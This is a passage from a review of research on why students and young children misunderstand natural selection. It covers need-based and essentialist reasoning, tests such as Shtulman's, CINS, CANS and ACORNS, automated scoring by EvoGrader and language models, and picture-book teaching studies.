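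A week after the last discussion, the children judged eight explanations of giraffes' necks and reindeer's antlers, which the lessons had not covered. Children who had not taken part in the discussions went from 51 per cent correct before the lessons to 54 per cent, while those who had taken part went from 40 to 94 per cent. They also gave good reasons for 63 per cent of their judgements, up from 2 per cent. One child asked, "where are my wings, where's my money tree?", observing that wanting things had never produced them.

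So nine-year-olds can learn to accept a purpose and reject a bad account of its origin, at least for a week. It is less certain how deeply they understood. The explanations in the lessons and the test followed the same templates, so a child could have done well by approving any explanation that mentioned "variation". Halls and colleagues also counted some reasons as correct that applied equally to the wrong explanation, such as that long-necked giraffes survived.

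The bad explanations were also all about animals that wanted a trait and decided to grow it. That is easier to dismiss than the simpler idea that organisms have what they need, which Kampourakis's gills exercise challenges. The children never had to write their own explanations, and comparing them with untaught children can't show that discussing explanations works better than simply teaching natural selection. At least one undergraduate course has since built lessons around Kampourakis's distinction, with students old enough to explain evolution in their own words.

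## The view that students overlook variation within species

Some psychologists think that picturing every beetle slowly turning brown is a more basic mistake than appealing to need, and they trace it to psychological essentialism, the intuition that members of a kind share a hidden nature that makes them alike. Differences among the members then look unimportant. If beetles are alike in everything that matters, birds can't select among them, and the population can turn brown only if every beetle does.

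### Two ways for a group to change

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom in which every child reads well. A teacher may have taught each of them to read, or the school may have admitted only good readers. In the second case, no child in the room has improved. The admission rule explains why the room contains only good readers, but not why any particular child can read.

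Richard Lewontin drew the same distinction in general terms in 1983. In a transformational explanation, a group changes because each of its members changes. His example was the evolution of stars, which all pass through similar stages as they age. In a variational explanation, a group changes because its members differ and some leave more copies than others, even if no member changes. Natural selection is variational, but it is less obvious which kind of explanation fits the training of a neural network.

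The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that Darwin could discover selection only by giving up what Mayr called typological thinking. To a typologist, each species has a fixed type, and individuals are imperfect copies of it. In population thinking, only the individuals and their differences exist in nature, and the type is just an average. The average colour of a beetle population can move from green towards brown even if no beetle has the average colour.

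*Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (Shtulman, 2006) lists several non-Darwinian theories, from Lamarck's to the philosopher Henri Bergson's. They differ on what drives evolution, but Shtulman interprets them all as describing change in a species' essence as a whole. Historians such as Mary Winsor have disputed that naturalists before Darwin were essentialists, but today's students could be essentialists even if those naturalists were not.

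### Why essentialism could be the root error

Children reason about hidden natures before they study biology. *Young children's acceptance of within-species variation* (Emmons and Kelemen, 2015) describes a 1991 experiment by Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman in which four-year-olds thought that a rabbit raised by monkeys would still have long ears and like carrots. The children's conclusion is sensible, and the intuition behind it is often useful. According to the review *childhood essentialism* (2025), this intuition encourages people to look past misleading appearances for hidden structure, as scientists do, but it also encourages stereotyping.

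Gelman and Marjorie Rhodes argued in a 2012 chapter that the same intuition makes evolution harder to understand. People who expect rabbits to be alike tend to notice what two rabbits share and overlook how their fur differs.

If essentialism is the root error, correcting the others might not be enough. Suppose a teacher convinces a student that needing a colour can't produce it and that nobody designed the beetles. If the student still pictures a population of identical green beetles, selection makes no sense, because birds that eat half of them leave the other half just as green. Having learned that species change, the student looks for something that could change every member, such as need, exercise, the climate or the passage of time. On this view, students turn to need-based explanations because essentialism keeps them from understanding selection.

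### Shtulman's test

Shtulman wanted to know whether students' errors were separate misconceptions or parts of one transformational theory. He tested 42 students at Harvard's summer school, 29 from high schools and 13 from colleges. The students had taken an average of 1.5 biology classes. Three biologists took the same test as a check on the questions. Shtulman told everyone to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they believed it.

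The test had 30 questions, five on each of six topics. A variational answer scored +1, a transformational answer −1 and an ambiguous one 0. The table shows one task from each topic and the share of all 45 participants who gave the variational answer.

| Topic | Task | Variational answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Shade 25 moth outlines to show samples from five dates between 1800 and 1900 | Dark moths exist from the start and become more common | 22% |
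| Inheritance | Predict the feathers of woodpeckers whose parents had clipped wings | Shorter feathers are no more likely than longer ones | 64% |
| Adaptation | Choose the best analogy to Darwin's theory for a basketball team's improvement | More people tried out for the same number of places | About 50% |
| Domestication | Rank six factors in the development of corn from a wild grass | The three that concern breeding matter more than sun, soil and rain | 31% |
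| Speciation | Say which of nine species, including lemurs, bees and algae, share an ancestor with humans | All nine | 38% |
| Extinction | Arrange bacterial fossils in a family tree | Some fossils belong to branches that died out | 20% |

The moth task illustrates essentialism most directly. Nearly half the participants (47 per cent) shaded the moths so that the whole population darkened together.

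Total scores ran from −22 to 30, with an average of −0.5. The biologists scored between 28 and 30. Shtulman then used a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, to divide the participants into 19 transformationists, 11 variationists and 15 "pre-variationists". The biologists' scores place them among the variationists, so only eight of the 42 students, or 19 per cent, reasoned as Darwin did. The transformationists made up 45 per cent of the students.

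The pre-variationists knew that animals inherit their parents' traits whether or not those traits are useful, and that the survival of some animals but not others matters for adaptation. On the other four topics, their scores did not differ significantly from the transformationists'. Shtulman suggests that they had learned "survival of the fittest" and "acquired traits are not inherited" as rules and fitted them into a transformational theory. A teacher who heard these students recite the rules might easily conclude that they understood selection.

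Students were also fairly consistent, with 89 per cent favouring one kind of reasoning on at least twice as many topics as not. This is evidence against Boersma and Geraedts's view that students construct their wrong answers on the spot. Twelve of the 19 transformationists endorsed natural selection as the best explanation of adaptation, apparently without realising that they had a different theory in mind.

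### Does consistency show that students have a theory?

A student who knew little biology would also do badly on every topic. Someone who has never heard that humans and algae share an ancestor scores −1 on that question, even if they don't believe in essences.

Wrong answers to the five analogy questions are harder to explain by ignorance, because the questions require no facts about animals. One question closely resembles Sober's classroom example. The average score on a college entrance test rises by thirty points at a private high school, and the variational explanation is that the school has stopped using a lower admission standard for the children of former pupils. The other options are that the school offered every student $100 for a better score, that returning students had learned more, and that scores rise each time a student takes the test.

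A student who guessed would choose the variational option 1.25 times in five. The transformationists chose it 0.3 times on average, so they seem to have actively preferred stories in which every member improves. (The comparison flatters the theory somewhat, because these same answers helped to determine who counted as a transformationist.)

The students wrongly chose automatic improvement 2.0 times out of five, growth 1.7 times and deliberate effort only once. If their main mistake were explaining change by goals, they would probably have chosen effort more often. However, none of the options described a change that happened merely because the group needed it, so the results don't rule out the need-based explanations that students often give for animals.

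On other questions, Shtulman's scoring doesn't separate answers that appeal to need from answers that describe uniform change. He asked how a darker environment might have made moths darker, and he gives "had to become darker" to blend in as an example of a transformational answer. Another researcher could count that answer as goal-based. The transformationists used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as the variationists. Sherry Southerland and colleagues had argued in 2001 that students have no theory of evolution, just a rule of thumb that need is a reason for change. Shtulman accepts that few of his students had thought about the mechanism before, but replies that their assumptions can be consistent even if they haven't worked them out.

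### Do people believe that animals vary?

If essentialism is the obstacle, people who see less variation within species should understand selection less well. Shtulman and Laura Schulz tested this in *The relation between essentialist beliefs and evolutionary reasoning* (2008). They asked participants whether all members of a familiar species have a certain trait or just most, for example whether all giraffes have spots. They also asked whether one could be born with a different version of the trait, such as a giraffe with a different kind of coat. Adults who thought more traits could vary understood evolution better. Children aged four to nine accepted variation only 20 per cent of the time on the first question.

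Shtulman later gave the same task to 165 American undergraduates, along with his test from 2006. In *Conflicting Views of Nature and Their Impact on Evolution Understanding* (2024), he reports that they thought 47 per cent of the traits do vary and 61 per cent could vary. He also measured how well they judged when events in the distant past happened and which animals compete or cooperate. The students tended to think nature is friendlier than it is. They attributed behaviour such as sharing food to more species than behaviour such as cannibalism, although the two kinds were equally common among the animals on the list.

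Belief in variation predicted understanding of evolution, but it explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in students' scores beyond what their gender and previous courses explained. When Shtulman entered all the measures together, the standardised coefficient was 0.19 for variation, 0.18 for time and 0.27 for competition. These results weaken the claim that essentialism is the single root error. A student may accept that some beetles are brown and others green but imagine that nearly all of them survive, and so not see why the difference matters.

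Even the modest link between variation and understanding is hard to interpret. Five of the 30 questions on the evolution test are about variation, so the two measures partly overlap. Noticing variation could help students learn how selection works, but learning how selection works could also teach them to notice variation. Shtulman makes the same point about competition.

### What happens when children hear what a trait is for

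Emmons and Kelemen suspected that the questions in the 2008 study had discouraged children from accepting variation. Children already have a standard picture of a giraffe, and a sentence like "giraffes have spots" suggests that all of them do. In an earlier experiment, many children aged five to eight had learned natural selection from a picture book about a varied population. This should have been almost impossible if they could not imagine that members of a species differ.

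Emmons and Kelemen invented four animals and told children that scientists had found only one of each. One, the hergob, had "fuzzier sprogs in its ears" that helped it hear danger. The children then chose between a picture in which all hergobs had fuzzier sprogs and one in which some had smoother ones. Each child answered 12 such questions, on internal organs, visible features and behaviour. In a second study, with different children, the researchers did not tell them what the traits were good for. Each study had 20 children in each age group.

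| Age | Accepted variation when told the trait's benefit | Accepted variation when not told |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | About 40% | 41% |
| 7–8 | 43% | 60% |

With the benefits included, the two age groups together accepted variation 41 per cent of the time, twice the rate in the 2008 study and marginally below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the benefits, the older children accepted it more often than they would have by guessing. The share of this age group that mostly rejected variation fell from 45 to 15 per cent, and the share that mostly accepted it rose from 25 to 45 per cent.

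The samples were small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the children to the two studies. Their test of the change among older children left out those with no clear preference, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). *Introducing CACIE*, which presents a test of children's ideas about evolution, states that research findings on whether children accept variation are contradictory.

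If the result holds up, it complicates the claim that essentialism comes first. Emmons and Kelemen suggest that children who hear what a trait is for infer that every member of the species needs it, and therefore that every member has it. In that case, goal-based reasoning would lead children to deny variation. *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016) describes the two biases as perhaps separate at first, with signs of merging by age seven or eight.

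Students may also have a good reason to expect most members of a species to share a useful trait, since selection tends to spread such traits. A biologist who learned only that fuzzy sprogs help hergobs hear danger might reasonably guess that most hergobs have them. Emmons and Kelemen accept that attending to a trait's function may be reasonable in some settings. They worry that the habit makes selection harder to learn, but they didn't test whether it does.

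### The Geneva study

In *Undergraduate Biology Students’ Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions*, Stern, Kampourakis and colleagues (2018) measured both biases in the same 93 first-year biology students. They asked the students how far they agreed with each of six statements and why.

Three of the statements were goal-based:

- Plants produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.
- Animals develop protective camouflage in order to avoid their predators.
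- Organisms have genes for producing all the molecules they need.

The other three were essentialist:

- Aside from differences of sex or age, members of the same species are identical.
- Species can change during evolution, but some characteristics always remain the same.
- Without external influences, an ecological community will remain stable indefinitely.

The researchers then coded whether each written explanation showed the intuition in question. One student wrote that "only the appearance changes but the members of a same species are identical", which is a fair summary of essentialism.

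Students who used more goal-based reasoning in their explanations agreed more with the goal-based statements (a standardised coefficient of 0.38), and those who used more essentialist reasoning agreed more with the essentialist statements (0.63). Neither kind of reasoning significantly predicted agreement with the other kind of statement. However, the students were explaining their answers to the same statements, so someone who agreed that members of a species are identical would naturally give an essentialist explanation. The regression may therefore show little more than that students' reasons matched their answers, which would make it weaker evidence for two separate biases than it seems.

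Students who agreed with one essentialist statement were hardly more likely to agree with the others. The correlations between the three statements were 0.13, 0.22 and −0.03, and higher ones would have been better evidence of a common bias. The correlations between the goal-based statements were no higher, and students who accepted the one about camouflage were slightly less likely to accept the one about genes. These results fit six loosely related beliefs at least as well as they fit two biases. The statements are also varied, and it is not obvious that believing ecosystems are stable has much to do with believing beetles are identical.

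The students' reasons matched their answers more reliably for the essentialist statements. Two thirds gave matching reasons for all three, compared with 14 per cent for the goal-based statements. So agreeing that animals develop camouflage "in order to" avoid predators is poor evidence of what a student thinks, as we would expect from Kampourakis's argument about the word "purpose".

### One cause, two causes or two labels?

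By 2024 Shtulman was calling the students' view "teleo-essentialist", meaning that a species' essence changes as a whole towards a goal. The name describes many answers well, but it doesn't settle whether the goal or the essence leads students astray. The two errors can come apart, as possible answers about the beetles show:

| | The beetles' need caused the change | Need had no effect |
|---|---|---|
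| **Every beetle changed** | They all turned brown because they had to hide | The climate slowly darkened them all |
| **The beetles differed** | Some were born brown because the species needed it, and birds ate the rest | Some happened to be brown, and birds ate more of the green ones |

Wrong answers should fall mostly in the top row if essentialism is the main problem, and mostly in the left-hand column if goal-based reasoning is. Answers in the top left corner, which are very common, fit both views. Researchers could learn more by asking students separately whether individual beetles changed and what caused the change, and by including useless traits, which the animal's needs can't explain.

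An experiment could go further by randomly assigning students to one of two lessons. One would teach variation without mentioning purpose, and the other would explain, without mentioning variation, why needs don't cause traits. If students give need-based answers only because essentialism leaves them without another explanation, the lesson on variation should reduce those answers too. If students deny variation because they think every animal gets what it needs, the lesson on needs should make them more willing to accept variation.

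A further problem is that denying variation is different from believing in essences. Someone can think that all tigers share a hidden nature and still accept that a tiger may be born white. When four-year-olds expected the rabbit to have long ears, their answer showed a belief in its nature, but it did not show that they thought all rabbits' ears are equally long. People may also overlook variation in wild animals simply because they rarely need to tell one deer from another. If so, practice in looking closely at individual animals should help students notice variation, even if they still believe in a hidden deer nature.

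## How tests detect selection-based reasoning

An interviewer can easily ask a student whether the individual beetles changed and then, separately, what changed them. A lecturer with 300 students can't interview them all, so researchers have written paper tests. Multiple-choice tests are quick to mark, while tests that require written explanations reveal more but take much longer to score.

### Building a test from students' mistakes

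Barnes and colleagues used a concept inventory, a test whose wrong options are based on known misconceptions. Anderson, Fisher and Norman (2002) describe how they made it in *Development and Evaluation of the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection*. They gave undergraduates open questions adapted from Bishop and Anderson's, collected the mistaken ideas in the answers, and added others from published research. They then wrote two questions on each of ten ideas, such as that resources are limited and mutations are random. The questions describe real research on Galápagos finches, Venezuelan guppies and Canary Islands lizards.

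Interviews with students helped identify questions that didn't work. One set of questions about blind cave salamanders was dropped because the animals are born with sight and later grow a membrane over their eyes, and explaining this took too long.

One question is about how finch populations with different beaks became separate species on different islands. The table paraphrases the answer options from *Samples questions for the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection* and includes the misconceptions that Anderson and colleagues list for them.

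| Option | Misconception |
|---|---|
| The finches varied, and on each island those best suited to the available food reproduced most | None (correct answer) |
| All the finches are essentially alike, and there are not really 14 species | New species are only a hypothetical idea |
| The finches on each island developed the beaks they needed before they reproduced | Organisms become new species because they try, want or need to |
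| Each island's environment gradually moulded the beaks, because the finches needed that shape to get food | Organisms become new species because they try, want or need to |

The labels miss some differences between the options. The third and fourth options share a label, but in the third the birds change during their own lives, while in the fourth the environment causes the change and no bird has to try anything. The phrase "essentially alike" also sounds like psychological essentialism, but the answer key classifies it as doubt about whether new species exist.

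Six of the 20 questions have at least one wrong option about what organisms need, want or try to do. When 206 community-college students took the test before studying natural selection, an average of 26 per cent answered these six correctly, about what guessing would produce. The average for the other 14 questions was 55 per cent. The gap fits the view that need-based explanations are tempting. However, Anderson and colleagues don't report how many students chose each wrong option, and the six questions also cover difficult topics, such as where variation comes from.

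These questions also weaken the evidence from the evolutionary medicine course, because several of them ask almost the same thing as the statement about needs on Barnes and colleagues' scale. A later course study removed the teleological questions.

### Does a wrong answer reveal what a student thinks?

A test answer sometimes clearly reflects the student's reasoning. A student whom Anderson and colleagues call Kim read one of the finch questions aloud and chose an option about the birds' need to eat different foods. She explained that the birds would die without those foods, so "they had to change to be able to eat". She thought "need" was the key word.

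After their lessons, Kim and six other students took an early version of the test and were interviewed. Their test scores ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and between 44 and 85 per cent of their relevant statements in the interviews were scientifically correct. The two sets of scores were highly correlated (about 0.88), but seven students is a very small sample, and some agreement was inevitable because the interviewers spent part of the time asking students to explain their test answers. A few students also did worse on the test than in the interview, perhaps because they stumbled over words such as "characteristic" and "dominant".

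In the later trial with 206 students, the test's reliability, a measure of how consistently its questions rank students, was 0.64 in one class and 0.58 in the other, where students were short of time. The usual minimum for a classroom test is 0.60. One question about how populations change had a correlation of only 0.16 with the total score, so students who did well overall were only slightly more likely than others to get it right.

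In *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, Nehm and Schonfeld (2008) gave 100 biology majors both the inventory and five essay questions, and interviewed 18 of them. The two tests gave similar results for students' correct ideas but significantly different results for their misconceptions. The misconceptions found in the essays completely matched those found in the interviews. They recommended a revised inventory for measuring correct ideas and revised essay questions for identifying misconceptions.

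The comparison was somewhat biased towards the essays, because three of the four interview questions came from the essay test or from Bishop and Anderson's original. Still, it makes sense that essays would reveal more. Some students thought that salamanders acquire "super" hearing or smell to make up for going blind, and then pass it on. A multiple-choice test can't detect such an idea unless its writers anticipated it.

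Kalinowski and colleagues (2016) developed the Conceptual Assessment of Natural Selection (CANS) to correct some of these weaknesses. Its 24 questions are about anteaters, bowhead whales, saguaro cacti and mosquitoes, and cover more misconceptions than the 2002 test. The CANS was substantially more reliable than the Force Concept Inventory, a respected physics test of the same type.

*Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* analyses almost 13,000 completed tests from 14 semesters of an introductory biology course. The average score rose from 10.9 before the course to 15.3 after. Most questions were of middling difficulty, so the test measured the weakest and strongest students imprecisely. Two questions fitted poorly with the rest. After the course, only 29 per cent of students answered the first correctly and 37 per cent the second. The figure for the second was slightly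 lower than before the course, which suggests a problem with the question, the teaching or both.

### Scoring students' own explanations

In ACORNS, short for Assessment of COntextual Reasoning about Natural Selection, students write an explanation instead of choosing one. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* quotes a question that asks how a biologist would explain the evolution of anteaters' long tongues from shorter ones.

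Raters mark each of nine ideas as present or absent. Six are scientific: variation, heredity, competition, limited resources, differences in survival or reproduction, and causes other than selection, such as drift. The other three are naive: need, use and disuse, and "acclimation", in which every individual gradually adjusts to its surroundings. Moharreri, Ha and Nehm (2014), in *EvoGrader*, call an answer "mixed" if it contains both scientific and naive ideas.

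*Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations* (Pan and Nehm, 2025) reproduces a student's explanation of how pulegone, a chemical found in some plants of the mint family, came to be in plants whose ancestors lacked it. The student first suggests that the environment "may have prompted a need for adaptation", then says that some plants may have had a mutation that produced pulegone, that these plants survived better, and that they replaced the others over generations. The raters marked variation, limited resources, differential survival and need as present, so the answer counts as mixed.

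Another student, quoted by Moharreri and colleagues, wrote that cacti without spines "had to have developed spines" to protect themselves, and that the trait was then favourable and passed to offspring. The raters found heredity, limited resources and differential survival in this answer, along with need and acclimation, so it is mixed too. The student never mentions that some cacti had spines while others did not.

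The two students probably don't understand selection equally well. Without the remark about need, the first student's answer would still be a good explanation, but the second's would not explain where the spines came from.

### The same student may answer differently about another species

Natural selection works the same way whether a plant gains a chemical or a salamander loses its sight, but students often explain the two cases differently. Nehm and Ha (2011), in *Item feature effects in evolution assessment*, analysed 1,200 explanations by biology majors. Students expressed significantly more naive ideas when explaining the loss of a trait than when explaining the gain of one. This was true for both animals and plants, and for comparisons both within and between species.

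*Effects of situated learning and clarification of misconceptions on contextual reasoning* reports that students averaged about 0.9 misconceptions when explaining how a trait appeared and 1.3 to 1.4 when explaining how one disappeared. They also used slightly fewer scientific ideas for losses, about 3.2 to 3.4 compared with 3.6 for gains. The gap in misconceptions, roughly 0.3 standard deviations, is noticeable but much smaller than the differences between students.

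The loss of a trait may be harder to explain by selection than the gain of one, because it is less obvious how an animal benefits from, for example, going blind. Disuse is also an easy explanation, as it was for Charlie, the student who wondered why bats would lose their eyes.

The species in a question also affects how students answer. *Exploring the influence of plant and animal item contexts* (Heredia, Furtak and Morrison, 2016) reports that, in earlier studies with open questions, students used more scientific ideas about animals than about plants, but just as many naive ones. It also summarises a 2010 study by Daniel Nettle in which questions about humans produced more correct ideas about variation and fewer misunderstandings than questions about other animals. ACORNS questions also vary in how familiar the species is, because a student may already know a story about penguins but have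 to work out an answer about a less familiar animal.

It is therefore risky to infer a general misconception from one answer. The student who wrote about cacti gave a need-based explanation of spines, but might have explained an anteater's tongue correctly. Progress is also easy to misjudge. If a class explains the gain of a trait before a course and the loss of one afterwards, the students may seem to have learned less than they did.

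These findings partly support Boersma and Geraedts's view that students construct answers on the spot. But they are averages, and an average can rise because a few students change their reasoning while others appeal to need every time. To find out how stable a student's reasoning is, a researcher would need that student's answers to several questions about different species and traits. *Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* notes that CANS has no question about a plant losing a trait, so the test allows only part of this comparison.

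### Marking by computer

Moharreri and colleagues report that human raters needed about four minutes to score each written explanation, or 685 hours for a collection of 10,270. The researchers used this collection to train EvoGrader, a free online program that scores ACORNS answers for the same nine ideas.

EvoGrader uses an older and simpler kind of machine learning than a chatbot does. It counts words, and for some ideas pairs of words, ignoring their position in the answer. During training, it learned how strongly each word or pair indicates that an idea is present. Pairs such as "had to" and "so that" were crucial for detecting the idea of need.

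Researchers usually measure a program's agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Percentage agreement can be misleading when an idea is rare. If only one answer in ten mentions acclimation, a program that never reports it will still agree with the raters 90 per cent of the time. On 1,100 new answers, EvoGrader's kappa was above 0.81 for all six scientific ideas, 0.85 for need and for use and disuse, and 0.72 for acclimation. EvoGrader did less well on another researcher's question about orchids, with kappa below 0.70 for the last two.

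Pan and Nehm compared EvoGrader with general language models on 1,000 answers. They gave each model the human raters' scoring instructions but no marked examples. The table shows kappa for five of the nine ideas.

| Idea | EvoGrader | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (largest version) | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Differential survival | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
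| Need | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Use and disuse | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Acclimation | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o made 703 errors in 9,000 decisions, compared with EvoGrader's 160. Some of GPT-4o's errors are debatable. For example, it credited the pulegone answer with heredity when the human raters had not, but the student did write that the new plants all contained the mutated material "through generations of reproduction".

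The comparison may also make EvoGrader look better than it is. The 1,000 answers came from earlier studies, and Pan and Nehm don't say whether any were used to train the program. Its perfect score on use and disuse is well above the 0.85 it achieved on new answers in 2014. Much stronger language models have since replaced all of those in the table, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would do, especially one given marked examples.

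### Need or shorthand?

None of the three instruments reliably distinguishes need-based explanations from selection-based explanations worded in terms of purpose, but ACORNS comes closest. A student who chooses the correct option about finches may understand selection or just recognise the textbook answer. The question also has no option like "finches have different beaks in order to eat different foods, because birds with suitable beaks left more young". An inventory could include pairs of such statements that give the same purpose but different origins, as Halls and colleagues did for children.

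A written answer shows whether the student can supply the history unprompted. *Measuring evolution learning* cites evidence that this helps. In a comparison with interviews of more than 100 students, ACORNS scores matched the interviews better than scores on a multiple-choice test did. But to interpret a mention of need, a teacher has to look at the other ideas in the answer. If the answer mentions need without variation, as the cactus answer does, it suggests a need-based explanation. If it also mentions variation and differential survival, as the pulegone answer does, the mention of need could be a real mistake or shorthand, and the label "mixed" doesn't distinguish between them.

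Better agreement with human raters won't solve this problem, because raters who agree with each other may all be misreading the same student. They are supposed to mark only inappropriate uses of "need", but Pan and Nehm point out that biologists disagree about when the language of purpose is appropriate. It would help more to ask the student whether the mutation for pulegone would have been any less likely if the plants had not needed it.

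## Teaching natural selection to young children with picture books

When Deborah Kelemen's group began teaching evolution to small children, American science standards left a full explanation of natural selection until students were 13 to 18. By that age, children have spent years explaining animals' traits by what the animals need. The group suspected that selection would be easier to learn before this habit set in, so they wrote a picture book about it for children as young as five. In *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014) tried the book with 93 children from Boston. They interviewed every child, so they could ask what a child meant by an answer.

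### The story of the pilosas

Pilosas are fictional mammals that look like anteaters and eat insects called milli bugs. The researchers made them up so that no child would already know anything about them. The table follows the summary of the 12-page version in *Young Children's Near and Far Transfer of the Basic Theory* (Emmons, Lees and Kelemen, 2017).

| Page | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Most pilosas once had wider trunks and a few had thinner ones. Now most have thinner trunks. Why? |
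| 3–4 | In the past, pilosas that ate milli bugs became healthy, and healthy pilosas had the energy to have many children. |
| 5 | The weather turns very hot, and most of the bugs move into underground tunnels. |
| 6 | Thinner trunks fit into the tunnels. Pilosas with wider trunks struggle, and only some of them find food. |
| 7 | The well-fed pilosas are strong, and the hungry ones are weak. |
| 8 | Pilosas with thinner trunks live long and have many children, who are born with thinner trunks. Some with wider trunks die childless, and others have one child, with a wider trunk. |
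| 9 | The parents grow old and die. Their children keep the trunks they were born with. Thinner trunks are now more common than before, though many pilosas still have wider ones. |
| 10 | The same thing happens again, and thinner trunks become the majority. |
| 11 | It happens again and again. |
| 12 | Most pilosas now have thinner trunks, and the question from page 2 has its answer. |

No pilosa in the book needs, wants or tries to have a thin trunk. Those with thinner trunks eat well "because their trunks could fit all the way to the bottom of the holes", according to the text quoted in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*. The researchers also avoided sentences like "giraffes' necks grew longer over time", which could suggest that each giraffe's neck grew. They kept the pictures plain to avoid distracting from the chain of events, and drew a visibly varied population to counter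 the essentialist assumption that all pilosas are alike.

The book doesn't explain where thin trunks came from, so children learn nothing about mutation. But a few pilosas have thin trunks before the bugs move underground, when such trunks are no special help. A child who notices this has a reason to doubt that the trunks appeared because the pilosas needed them.

### What the children had to explain

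In the first experiment, an interviewer tested 28 children aged five or six and 33 aged seven or eight, one at a time. Before hearing the story, each child saw pictures of an invented population, different from the one in the story, and its habitat, both long ago and now. The interviewer then asked ten questions. For five of them, which tested single facts, the child chose between two pictures and gave a reason. One of these was whether birds with big or small beaks were less healthy after the weather changed. A child who chose small beaks "because they got less food" received credit, but one who chose them "because there was no sun" did not.

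The other questions required explanations. The most important was why the population had changed, and the interviewer then asked what had happened to the animals with each version of the trait. Nobody corrected wrong answers. After a ten-minute reading, the child answered the same kinds of questions about the pilosas and then about another new animal.

The researchers placed each interview at one of five levels:

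- **Level 0:** The child knew fewer than four of the five facts.
- **Level 1:** The child knew the facts but could not combine them into a correct explanation, or expressed a misconception.
- **Level 2:** The child explained that animals with one version of the trait survived better because they could get food.
- **Level 3:** The child added that these animals had more young.
- **Level 4:** The child also described this happening over several generations.

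A child who expressed even once the misconception that animals gain a useful trait by growing up, eating or needing it could score no higher than Level 1. However, a child could reach Level 2 with an explanation that said the wide-trunked pilosas starved but didn't mention offspring.

Level 2 was the minimum for being credited with an understanding of selection. The table shows the percentage of children who reached it.

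| Experiment and age | Before the story | Pilosas, same day | New animal, same day | Pilosas, 3 months later | New animal, 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 5–6 | 11 | 54 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| First, 7–8 | 42 | 90 | 79 | 87 | 87 |
| Second, 5–6 | 0 | 82 | 51 | – | – |
| Second, 7–8 | 37 | 100 | 100 | – | – |

In the first experiment, 15 of the 28 younger children (54 per cent) reached Level 2 after the story, compared with three (11 per cent) before it. The questions after the story were about the pilosas, whose history the children had just heard. The result for a new animal, 43 per cent, is a better measure of whether they could use the idea themselves, although the difference between the two tests was not statistically significant.

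Three months later, 21 of the younger children and 23 of the older ones came back. Neither group had forgotten a significant amount. The older children had at first explained a new animal slightly less well than the pilosas, but at the follow-up they did about equally well with a new animal and the pilosas.

The second experiment had 16 children in each age group and used a rewritten story. In the original ten-page version, wide and thin trunks were equally common at first, and many wide-trunked pilosas died soon after the bugs moved. The new version spread the change over many generations and added that pilosas keep the trunks they were born with. Afterwards, half the older children described selection over several generations when they explained the pilosas.

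The second experiment confirms that a story of this kind works, but it can't show whether the better results came from the improved book. The interviewers also prompted the children more this time, repeatedly asking "What happened next?", and the children were on average three to six months older.

### After-school programmes and classrooms

Almost half the parents in the second experiment had a graduate degree, and the children heard the story in a quiet laboratory. *Changing Minds* reports a repeat of the experiment with 32 children at three after-school programmes around Boston, where other children were passing in the corridors. Half of the 32 were Hispanic, and many spoke a second language.

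Half of the five- and six-year-olds reached at least Level 2 for the pilosas, but the group did significantly worse with a new animal. Only one of the 16 seven- and eight-year-olds had reached Level 2 before the story. Afterwards, 81 per cent used both unequal survival and unequal reproduction to explain the pilosas, and the older group did not do significantly worse with a new animal.

Older children learned more in the laboratory too, but there they had started with more knowledge. In the after-school programmes, 75 per cent of the older children and 88 per cent of the younger ones lacked the basic facts at the start, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain much of the older children's advantage. Older children may find it easier to accept that animals of the same species differ from one another. They are also better at remembering a long story and talking about it, so the interviews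 may underestimate what a five-year-old has understood.

Emmons and colleagues then took the book into two classrooms at a school where 85 per cent of pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. They taught 20 kindergartners, aged about six, and 17 second-graders, aged about eight. The researchers read the pilosa story to each whole class and, a week later, a story about dormits. Dormits eat nuts. In the story, the nuts start to grow mostly on the highest branches, which dormits with longer backs can reach. The children then discussed what the two stories had in common.

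The interviews included new cases of "near transfer", where the trait again affected how well the animals could get food, and "far transfer", where it affected how well they could hide. In one far transfer case, the grass had become shorter, so animals with shorter ears could hide better from a flying predator. A child could not solve this problem by repeating that the animals with the bigger body part got more to eat.

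After the second book, all the second-graders reached at least Level 2 for a new animal in the near-transfer test. In the far-transfer test, 69 per cent reached Level 3 or 4, and a month later 63 per cent reached at least Level 2. These results are the best evidence in the storybook studies that children learned a general idea rather than just a plot about food.

The kindergartners learned more slowly. Only 15 per cent reached Level 2 for the pilosas after the first book, far fewer than in the laboratory or the after-school programmes. In near transfer, 35 per cent reached that level after the second book and 47 per cent a month later. In the camouflage test after the second book, 60 per cent did not show even partial knowledge of the facts, and half tried to explain the camouflaged animals by what the animals ate. Six-year-olds may not know much about camouflage, but many of these children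 seem to have learned a rule about food.

Before the lessons, the children's most common mistake was to attribute the differences between animals to age. The interviewers told them several times that all the animals were fully grown, but 75 per cent of the kindergartners and 71 per cent of the second-graders still treated animals with different traits as younger and older. Only 5 per cent of the kindergartners and 12 per cent of the second-graders mentioned a need, an effort or a purpose, so if need-based reasoning is the main obstacle to learning selection, most of these children did not express it.

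### Lessons taught by teachers

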